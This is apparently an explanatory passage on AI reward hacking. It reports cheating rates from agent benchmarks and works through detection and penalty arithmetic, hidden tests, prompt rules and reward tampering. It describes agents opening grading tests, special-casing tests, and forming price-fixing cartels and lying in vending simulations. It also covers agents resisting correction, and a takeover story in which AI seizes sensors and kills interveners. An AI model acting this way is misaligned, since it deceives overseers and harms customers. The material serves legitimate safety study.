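The way developers choose training tasks can make this problem worse. According to the post, a model learns most from tasks that it usually fails but sometimes passes, for example once in 64 attempts. If every attempt gets the same score, the learning algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. Suppose the payroll tests contain a typo and expect £123 instead of £132. Honest attempts always fail, and one attempt in 64 passes by special-casing the test. The developer's records show 63 failures and one success, just as they would for a valuable hard problem, so the developer keeps the task. In training, the cheating attempt is the only one that scores above average, so the algorithm reinforces it.

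### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

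The results in the table come from the tracker, except those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
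| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models have clearly improved on these scenarios, and the gap between companies suggests that training capable agents does not have to produce cheating. Even at the lowest rate, a model would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 tasks.

All five models examined in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to cheat on computer-security tasks. The more capable models did not try to cheat consistently more often, which supports the view that training methods matter. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute considers its counts lower bounds because the AI monitor that examined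 the runs may have missed some attempts.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put a folder containing the solution and the grading tests within the agent's reach and recorded whether the agent opened these files. When not warned about shortcuts, Claude Opus 5 opened them in 30.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.5%. The researchers also gave these two models and two others the ImpossibleBench tasks, where all four cheated 78–100% of the time. On a third test, EvilGenie, none cheated more than 2% of the time. GLM-5.2, an open model, opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do when a task can't be done honestly.

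It's also debatable whether every agent that opened the files was cheating. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so, and offered to redo the work without them.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the measurement uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheats as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours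 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these results reliable.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose passing the tests earns a reward R. A checker catches a cheat with probability *q*, cancels the reward and imposes a penalty P. If H is the expected reward for honest work, cheating pays when

(1 − *q*)R − *q*P > H.

Solving for *q* shows that cheating pays as long as

*q* < (R − H) / (R + P).

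Suppose the reward R and the penalty P are both 10, and an honest failure earns 0. If the payroll tests are correct and the assistant can write a working program 90% of the time, honest work earns an average of H = 9. Cheating earns an average of 10 − 20*q*, where *q* is the chance of being caught, so honest work earns more if the checker catches more than 5% of cheats. If the typing error makes the task impossible, H is 0, and the checker has to catch more than half.

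| Task | Expected reward for honest work | Detection rate needed with no penalty | Detection rate needed with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: honest work succeeds 90% of the time | 9 | 10% | 5% |
| Hard: honest work succeeds 40% of the time | 4 | 60% | 30% |
| Impossible | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Impossible, with 5 points for saying so | 5 | 50% | 25% |

If getting caught carries no penalty, a checker that catches 99% of cheats still leaves a small incentive to cheat on an impossible task, because an honest assistant earns no reward. A spot check that works well on ordinary tasks can therefore fail completely on impossible ones.

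Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors detected 86–89% of cheating attempts on the short problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. With a penalty of 10, cheating on an impossible task would earn an average reward of 1.6 if the monitor caught 42% of attempts, and −3 if it caught 65%. As with the AI critics of research reports, these detection rates might fall if developers trained a model against the monitor.

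A larger penalty lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. With a penalty of 90, catching just over 10% of cheats would be enough on the impossible task, provided the checker never accused an honest assistant. If it wrongly accuses 5% of honest attempts, the average reward for honest work falls from 9 to about 4 on the easy task and to −4.5 on the impossible task. Cheating on the impossible task averages 0 if the checker catches 10% of cheats, so it is again rewarded more than honest work. Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating, which is why METR says a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried.

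The formula treats each assistant separately, but agents increasingly work in teams and see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Fewer cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, but 34% still did. A developer who catches a cheat in a team therefore also needs to remove it from the shared record.

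### Hidden and varied tests

The simplest fix for the payroll program is to hide the tests, so the assistant doesn't know which shift to special-case. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on the software repairs, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests. Models could still special-case.

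A developer can combine the two approaches by showing the assistant a few tests and grading it on others. The line that returns £132 would then fail a hidden test of a shift from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. This approach can still fail if the assistant finds the hidden tests. In the experiment with the planted folder, agents opened the grading tests in 339 of 2,183 runs. Hidden tests have to be out of the agent's reach, and the software library example shows that developers can misjudge what an agent can reach.

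The developer could generate random shifts after the assistant submits its program, instead of storing hidden tests, so that there are no answers to find beforehand. But the developer would then need a working payroll program to calculate the correct pay for each shift. Without one, the developer could check a general rule, such as that splitting a shift in two doesn't change the total pay. A program that ignores the night rate and pays £12 for every hour would also pass this check, so the developer would need several such checks.

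Tests have more gaps than their designers usually notice. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 tasks. They succeeded on 22%, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular test of agents' computer skills. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of tasks with this weakness, confirmed 331 of them after further attacks. Many tasks allowed several cheats, so closing one gap was often not enough. To fix the gaps, the first paper has a model attack the tests, repair them and attack again, while checking that honest solutions still pass. A stronger model may still find a gap that the attacking model missed.

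### Removing impossible tasks

Better tests don't help an honest assistant whose task is impossible. If the hidden tests contain the £123 error, every correct program fails, and the assistant has more to gain from finding those tests.

The developer could require a working solution for each task before using it. Running a correct payroll program through the tests would expose the typing error. Someone who hadn't written the tests could then try to solve the task from the description alone, which might reveal requirements that the description leaves out. Terminal Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks after outsiders reviewed them.

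This check is less useful for the tasks that developers of the most capable models want most, because those tasks may have no known solution. A reference solution can also contain the same mistake as the answer key, as FrontierMath's errors suggest. Filtering out every task that no model has solved would remove many impossible tasks, but also the hardest solvable ones. It would still keep impossible tasks that a model passed by cheating, so someone has to examine the successes as well as the failures.

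A sound task can also become impossible later, for example when a website closes or a server fails. AISI once misconfigured a security task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

### Credit for saying "I could not do this"

Since some impossible tasks will always get through, a developer can reward the assistant for honestly admitting failure on them. In the table above, giving 5 points for an honest admission halves the detection rate needed. The assistant still has a reason to attempt a hard task before giving up. If it succeeds 40% of the time and admits failure otherwise, it averages 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 points, compared with 5 for giving up at once. But if its chance of success is only 2%, it averages 5.1 points by trying, so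 it has little incentive to make an effort.

Zhong and colleagues tested a version of this idea without training. They let models end a task by flagging it for a person. On one set of software repairs, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on solvable tasks fell slightly.

A developer could train an assistant to admit failure by planting tasks that are known to be impossible and rewarding it for giving up on those tasks but no others. The assistant would then have no reason to give up on a solvable task. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that this could go wrong because planted tasks will often be easy to recognise, such as when the file that the assistant has to edit doesn't exist. If the assistant never meets a task that turns out to be impossible only after hours of work, it may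 learn that admitting failure is rewarded early in a task but never later. It would then still keep working on long tasks until it found a way to cheat.

The developer can respond by planting tasks whose faults appear late, although these cost more to build and run. According to the post, the different companies that supply training tasks may also disagree about when an assistant should stop and ask the user, so an assistant might learn to recognise each supplier's style instead of a general rule. This is a guess, with no direct evidence from companies' training data. OpenAI says it will train its models to be more honest about their actions and failures, but its report doesn't explain how it will reward this on long tasks.

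### Clear rules in the prompt

Sometimes an assistant cheats because nobody has told it what counts as cheating. On contradictory versions of the short coding problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt. Adding an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test reduced the rate to 1%. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

Roth and colleagues tested how specific a rule has to be. The table shows how often each agent opened the planted files.

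| Model | No rule | Avoid unintended solutions | Do not exploit leaked information | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

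For most models, a rule that named the forbidden files almost eliminated the behaviour. But developers can name a loophole only after they discover it, so Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case. That warning roughly halved the rate of the behaviour for four models and raised it for Gemini. Even a precise rule can be open to interpretation. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the files didn't forbid running them.

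In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 22 models and 23 computer-security puzzles. Without a rule, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks. A request to solve the puzzles legitimately reduced this to 18.6%, and a list of forbidden actions with a threat of automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 30.4% of tasks without a rule, 69.6% with the request, and none with the threat. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the strictest rule.

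The rules did not make the models less capable. Between the loosest and strictest prompts, total passes fell from 210 to 185, but honest solutions rose from 132 to 174. Some models had evidently been looking up answers to puzzles they could solve themselves.

The prompt also affects more serious misconduct. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding computer systems when they had the instructions and software that its customers use. These results are for models that had already finished training. During training, a rule in the prompt doesn't change the reward, so an assistant that breaks the rule without being caught learns that breaking a stated rule is rewarded. This is one reason some researchers prefer inoculation prompting, where the prompt allows the shortcut.

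### Holding back a model

If a model still cheats after all this, its developer can decide not to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. According to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and on another of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

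The decision kept a worse model away from customers and gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fix the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. OpenAI has not shown which changes produced that low rate, so other developers can't easily copy them.

A model that cheats can also pass a release test by luck if enough versions are tested. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, all of which cheat, and each has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 88%, so the test gives little protection if the company releases the first version that passes. The company can reduce this risk by using new scenarios for each version, or by relying on outside testers who keep their scenarios private, as Gray Swan does.

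A release test also doesn't protect anyone from a model that the company uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

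## What if the harm falls on other people or comes after the grading?

The nurse in the payroll example had no say in the assistant's reward, but better tests would still have protected the nurse because the care home also wanted the wages to be right. In other cases, an assistant can give its grader exactly what the grader wants while harming someone else, or while causing harm that won't appear for a year.

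Suppose an online shop rewards a sales assistant for profit. The shop sells boots that keep out a shower but not a puddle. With an honest description, five of every 100 visitors buy a pair, and the shop makes £20 on each. When the assistant writes "fully waterproof", seven buy. The reward rises from 100 to 140 because it counts the shop's extra £40 profit but not the £160 lost by the two extra customers, who each spent £80 on boots they can't use.

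A housing association uses another assistant to look after its buildings, and rewards it each month for the money it saves. One month the assistant cancels a boiler inspection, which saves £1,000. Without the inspection, the boiler has a 40% chance of failing a year later, at a cost of £5,000. In thousands of pounds:

reward for the episode = 1

true value = 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1

The association did save £1,000 that month, so the grade is correct. By the time the boiler fails, training has already made such cancellations more common. Cancelling is a bad choice if the chance of failure is above 20%, but the reward is 1 regardless of that chance.

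### Training on buyers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a version of the first story. They had a language model write competing messages about a product, a political candidate or a news event, such as two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personalities, who chose between the messages. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other method, *text feedback*, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

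They trained two small open models on 1,024 items for each task and tested them on 1,024 others. GPT-4o then compared the messages with their sources and flagged deceptive ones. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | Messages flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
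| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in every row except the last, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that both models used more populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouraged harmful behaviour more on social media.

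The figures in the paper's abstract make the trade-off between sales and honesty look worse than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training runs, and the 14% is a rise from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained in sales. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. A shop could probably remove the false claims and keep most of the extra sales.

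Real people also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training to the ones it wrote before, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated buyers were therefore a fair guide to what people find persuasive. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and none of them used the product.

### Models told to make a profit

Business simulations show what finished models do when profit is their only instruction. In Vending-Bench 2, built by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. The simulation doesn't train the models, so their conduct reflects their earlier training.

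*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs of the Arena with 13 leading models. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception or price-fixing. An AI judge classified each email, and a program compared its factual claims with the simulator's records. By this method, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs.

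In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, writing as "Charlie Downs", invited a rival to join other operators in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The agreement would have cost customers money, and no agent's score depended on how customers fared.

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues could examine summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 of the flagged emails. The summaries confirmed a bad intention in 33, mostly cases of collusion, but the main judge found no such intention behind the false claims. In another 69 emails that had looked harmless, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. These counts are probably too low, because a summary can omit a motive.

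Agents short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, though the link weakened when models from other companies did the judging. Falling revenue made no detectable difference. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one. Cheating spread in a similar way among the teams of coding agents.

In Andon Labs' tests, the conduct of successive Claude models improved and then got worse again. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel and sent competitors to expensive suppliers, which it later denied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better and joined cartels less often, but also made less money. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on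 it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic links this conduct to a record balance of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the solo test. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the competitive round with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. The winner also acted in bad faith. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

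Across 13 models, Li and colleagues found that a model's profit ranking did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. Opus 4.8's lower earnings therefore do not necessarily mean that honesty costs money.

### Feedback without further training

A harmful incentive can also arise after training has ended. An agent that runs a social media account reads the responses to its earlier posts before writing the next one. If angry posts draw more replies, the agent has more and more examples of successful angry posts to copy, even though its weights never change.

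Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this *in-context reward hacking*, where feedback during use increases both the agent's performance on its objective and the harmful side effects. In one experiment, GPT-4 revised its tweets over several rounds, and they became more engaging but also more toxic, even when it was explicitly told to avoid toxic tweets. The same happened when four such agents competed, and the problem was worse in larger Claude 3 models.

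Errors can drive a similar loop. When an action failed in Pan's experiments with simulated tools, the agents looked for another way to finish the task. The more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. For example, an agent that can't make a payment from one account might try another without permission.

These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But newer agents also adapt to what they read, and work for much longer. Correcting the training reward would not remove the loop, and a test lasting one or two rounds could miss it. Pan recommends evaluating agents over more rounds, with more kinds of feedback and with unusual events added.

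### Putting other people into the reward

The shop could reduce the assistant's reward when customers are harmed, for example by deducting £80 for each complaint about leaking boots. If one disappointed customer in five complains, the average deduction for the two extra sales is 2 × 0.2 × £80 = £32, which is still less than the £40 they bring in. Multiplying the deduction by five, to £400 per complaint, allows for the customers who stay silent. This raises the average for the two sales to £160 and removes the incentive to make them.

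The breaker then puts the assistant in charge of complaints. The shop deducts £400 for each complaint that gets through, so the false description pays again if fewer than one disappointed customer in 20 manages to complain. Training therefore favours replies that wear people down. The shop can respond with a spot check like the clerk's. A month later, it can survey a random tenth of its buyers and deduct £800 for each one it finds with useless boots.

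A survey finds only harm that respondents know about. Vending machine customers don't see the emails in which operators agree on the price of water, and someone who lives downstream of the boot factory isn't on the shop's customer list, so wouldn't be surveyed. If the reward leaves some people out, training can shift harm onto them.

A large enough gain can outweigh any deduction, but an attempt that breaks a firm rule gets the lowest possible score, however much it sold. Such a rule has to be part of the reward or of the software around the model. El and Zou put their rule in the instructions, while training kept rewarding whatever persuaded the audience.

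Instructions can still help after a model has been trained. Pan's Machiavelli benchmark consists of text adventure games with labels for harmful actions. Agents trained to maximise reward in these games behaved less morally than agents that chose actions at random. But in one game that gave points for killing a character, a language model told to act ethically recognised which action would earn the points and declined to take it.

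Software can enforce some rules. In Li and colleagues' study, the agents' emails contained 137 false claims about payments, and the agents' bank records could have shown that all of them were false. In 73% of those cases, the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day, so telling it to check first might not have helped. A program that compared each email with the records could have blocked the false ones.

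Most harms are harder to define than a payment that never happened. A rule such as "never risk a breakdown" would forbid almost everything a building manager does, so it needs a threshold, like "never cancel an inspection if the chance of failure is above 5%". The assistant then has a reason to estimate the chance at 4%. Even if its estimates are honest, cancelling 20 inspections at 4% each gives a 56% chance of at least one failure.

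Rules also cover only the harms that someone thought of, and Pan found it difficult to predict which harms a given goal would produce in a given game. A *side-effect penalty* tries to avoid the need for a list:

reward = task reward − λ × (difference between the world after the action and the world if the assistant had done nothing)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty the assistant gets for disturbing things. If λ is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the assistant does nothing.

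This penalty would not reliably protect the boiler. If the inspection goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, cancelling it is a change, so the assistant loses points. But if somebody has to book the inspection, the assistant loses points for booking it, because doing nothing would mean no inspection. In the shop, the penalty does little to separate dishonest sales from honest ones, because in both a customer pays £80 and receives a pair of boots. The penalty is more useful against large, irreversible disruptions than against ordinary harm, and applying it still requires predicting what will happen next year.

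### Taking the reward back later

The housing association could give the reward now and take it back if the boiler fails. Cancelling the inspection then earns −1 on average and keeping it earns 0, so training favours keeping it. Hindsight feedback did something similar for shopping advice by simulating the outcome, but a simulation includes only the breakdowns its designers included.

Many learning algorithms give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 a month, a loss twelve months away counts for only 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 of its full value. Cancelling the inspection then earns a total reward of about 1 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.44, so training reinforces it again. The monthly factor has to be above about 0.944 for the delayed loss to outweigh the gain.

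Waiting also slows training. The false report about the company's accounts took five rounds to become the more likely choice. If unlearning a habit also takes five rounds, it would take five months with monthly grades but five years with yearly ones, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Supervising thousands of buildings at once provides more data per round but doesn't shorten the wait.

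Blame is also harder to assign. Suppose the assistant makes 200 decisions a year and gets one grade for all of them. If each of the other 199 decisions independently moves the grade up or down by about 1 point, together they typically move it by √199 ≈ 14 points. Cancelling the inspection lowers the grade by 1 point on average. To estimate that difference with a standard error of half a point, the developer would need about 1,600 yearly grades with the inspection and 1,600 without it. If each decision had its own grade, 24 cancelled inspections would be enough.

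An engineer who examines the broken boiler can often name the cause, which lets the developer take back the reward for that one decision. But the reward now depends on what the engineer finds. If the engineer traces a failure to the cancelled inspection with probability *d*, cancelling earns

1 − 0.4 × 5 × *d* = 1 − 2*d*,

which is positive whenever *d* is below 50%. An assistant whose episode ends this month gains nothing by misleading next year's engineer. One that can lose its reward next year may learn to scatter the maintenance records, or to hire a contractor who always blames the manufacturer. The longer episode gives it a reason to care about the boiler and also a reason to care about the investigation. Approving each step in advance avoids rewarding the assistant for how the investigation turns out.

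### A world without bad reports

In 2021 Christiano imagined a whole economy that relies on this kind of repair. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* goes as follows:

1. AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People can no longer judge the plans, so they judge results, such as bank balances, sales and war games.
2. The first failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look cheerful.
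3. People fix these failures with delayed grading. Fraud that comes to light later brings a large negative reward, and corrected accounts replace the false ones. People also add satellites, cameras and audits of the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year.
4. Drones become able to rob and kidnap people without anyone knowing who sent them. New surveillance and bookkeeping trace each attack to someone who has to pay for it, so harm to strangers now lowers the reward of every AI. People are safe, but they don't understand how the system works.
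5. Machines come to build and maintain the sensors, and enforce the rules. People can find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI. Watchdog systems trained to find dangers always report some, and people stop listening.
6. Eventually AI systems seize the sensors and data centres and feed them good news for ever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. No report ever shows a problem.

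Every repair in the story works for a time. Delayed grading stops the Ponzi schemes, and counting harm to strangers stops the kidnappings. Each repair also makes people more dependent on measurements, while the machines gain more control over what those measurements show. People can improve the sensors only as fast as they can think of new ways they might be deceived, and by the end that is far too slow. For a while they could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily.

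### How much the story has to assume

Christiano did not present this story as the most likely future. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He also assumes that training gives the systems the aim it seems to reward, which is to make things look good to people using all their instruments. He considered this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story. Systems with some other aim would probably cause trouble sooner, and better sensors would do less to stop them.

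The story also assumes that AI plans well enough over long periods that nobody can compete without it, and that the world changes quickly. Christiano guessed that the change would take between 3 and 30 years and set the story near the fast end. He thought people would have a much better chance of solving the problem if they had more time.

Readers who replied to the story doubted that events would get so far. One expected wars and a less competent society, and another thought AI propaganda might drive people collectively mad first. Christiano partly agreed about competence, and had himself suggested that AI systems might commit so much fraud and theft that the means of correcting them would break down much earlier. He was less worried about propaganda because he thought an AI about as capable as the attacker's could recognise a manipulative message and warn the reader.

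Another reader asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't collect a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that it could do so only if people could understand the evidence. The plan might depend on tiny machines or interacting computer systems whose behaviour no person can follow, and people have already heard many false alarms. He acknowledged that this was one of the main ways the story was gloomier than his usual view. This is also the easiest part of the story to challenge, because debate is meant to let people check such accusations. In his version, developers already use methods like debate, or better ones, but these methods aren't enough.

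Some readers thought the story showed a failure of coordination more than a failure of training. Christiano insisted that each machine in the story is misaligned, because the adviser knows its client will object to the Ponzi scheme and goes ahead anyway. But he thought countries might be able to agree to stop until they understood the technology better, with AI helping to negotiate and enforce the agreement, and that this might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster.

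## What if the assistant changes the reward or the evidence behind it?

In Christiano's story, AI systems had to seize the sensors that people used to judge them. An AI office assistant may already have access to the measurements people use to judge it, because maintaining them can be part of its job.

Suppose 100 customers of a broadband company report a fault each week. An assistant sends out the engineers and maintains a dashboard that shows how many faults the company fixed within two days. The developer uses this number as the weekly reward. If the assistant works honestly, the dashboard shows 80. The assistant could raise the number to 95, without any extra repairs, by interfering in one of three places.

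| What the assistant interferes with | How the dashboard gets to 95 |
|---|---|
| The reward code | It rewrites the dashboard program to count a fault as fixed while the company waits for a part |
| The information the grader receives | It records a repair as finished when the engineer sets out |
| The person who grades | It persuades the manager to allow two *working* days, without mentioning customers who lose their connection on a Friday |

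Training could come across any of these by accident, just as it reinforced carelessness in the invoice example.

### Which reward does a plan count?

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent has something to gain from tampering. They use causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. A diagram of the broadband company would contain three routes from the assistant's action to its reward:

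action → repairs → records → reward

action → records → reward

action → dashboard program → reward

An agent that maximises reward can have a reason to influence anything on these routes, but the company wants it to use only the first. A diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. Whether tampering increases the reward depends on the probabilities and reward values involved.

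Suppose rewriting the program takes so much time that the company fixes only 70 faults on time in the first week. After that, the dashboard shows 95 a week, while the true number returns to 80. Over a four-week episode, honest work earns a reward of 4 × 80 = 320, and rewriting the program earns 70 + 3 × 95 = 355.

Now let R(S, Θ) be the number that program Θ shows when the world is in state S. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive, so it maximises

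R(S₁, Θ₁) + R(S₂, Θ₂) + R(S₃, Θ₃) + R(S₄, Θ₄),

where Θ₂ is whatever program is running in the second week. A different agent could score every future week with the program it has today:

R(S₁, Θ₁) + R(S₂, Θ₁) + R(S₃, Θ₁) + R(S₄, Θ₁).

Today's program would still count 80 faults in each later week, so rewriting it now earns only 70 + 3 × 80 = 310. That is less than honest work earns, so the third route is gone from the diagram. The second route remains because neither today's program nor tomorrow's detects false records, and recording every repair early earns 4 × 95 = 380.

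Scoring plans by the present reward can also make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues show this in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the settings itself. The agent's best strategy depends on how it scores its plans.

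| How the agent scores plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Sets both rocks and diamonds to earn reward, then collects both |
| By its present reward, knowing that a new reward would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward, planning as if that reward will never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

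Only the last agent does what the designer wants, and the proof that it won't tamper assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

To deal with false records, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An assistant that records a repair early would then gain nothing, because it still believes that the customer has no connection. But the grader would have to read those beliefs correctly, which is the problem the builders in the SmartVault game could not solve.

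These results concern agents that plan by adding up rewards. A language model doesn't necessarily work this way, and ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior led to the reward it received, even if the reward code had changed. A developer could get part of the benefit by keeping a protected copy of the original dashboard program and using it to calculate every reward.

### Would an advanced AI seize control of its reward?

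*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the problem would remain even if people could measure exactly what they wanted. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward.

The AI's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both explanations fit everything the AI has seen. It can find out which is right by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the AI concludes that only the camera's number matters. Its best plan is now to make the camera see a 1 for ever and to stop anyone from interfering. More energy can always make the camera a little safer, so the AI would compete with people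 for all the energy on Earth.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The AI is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs an experiment if the answer is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the explanation that people intended.
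4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action available to the AI would give it control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced AI can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen doesn't think these assumptions hold for every system. The third would be false for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than an explanation that involves a computer on Earth. The fourth would be false for an AI that plans only for its next few rewards, because an experiment would take up too much of that time.

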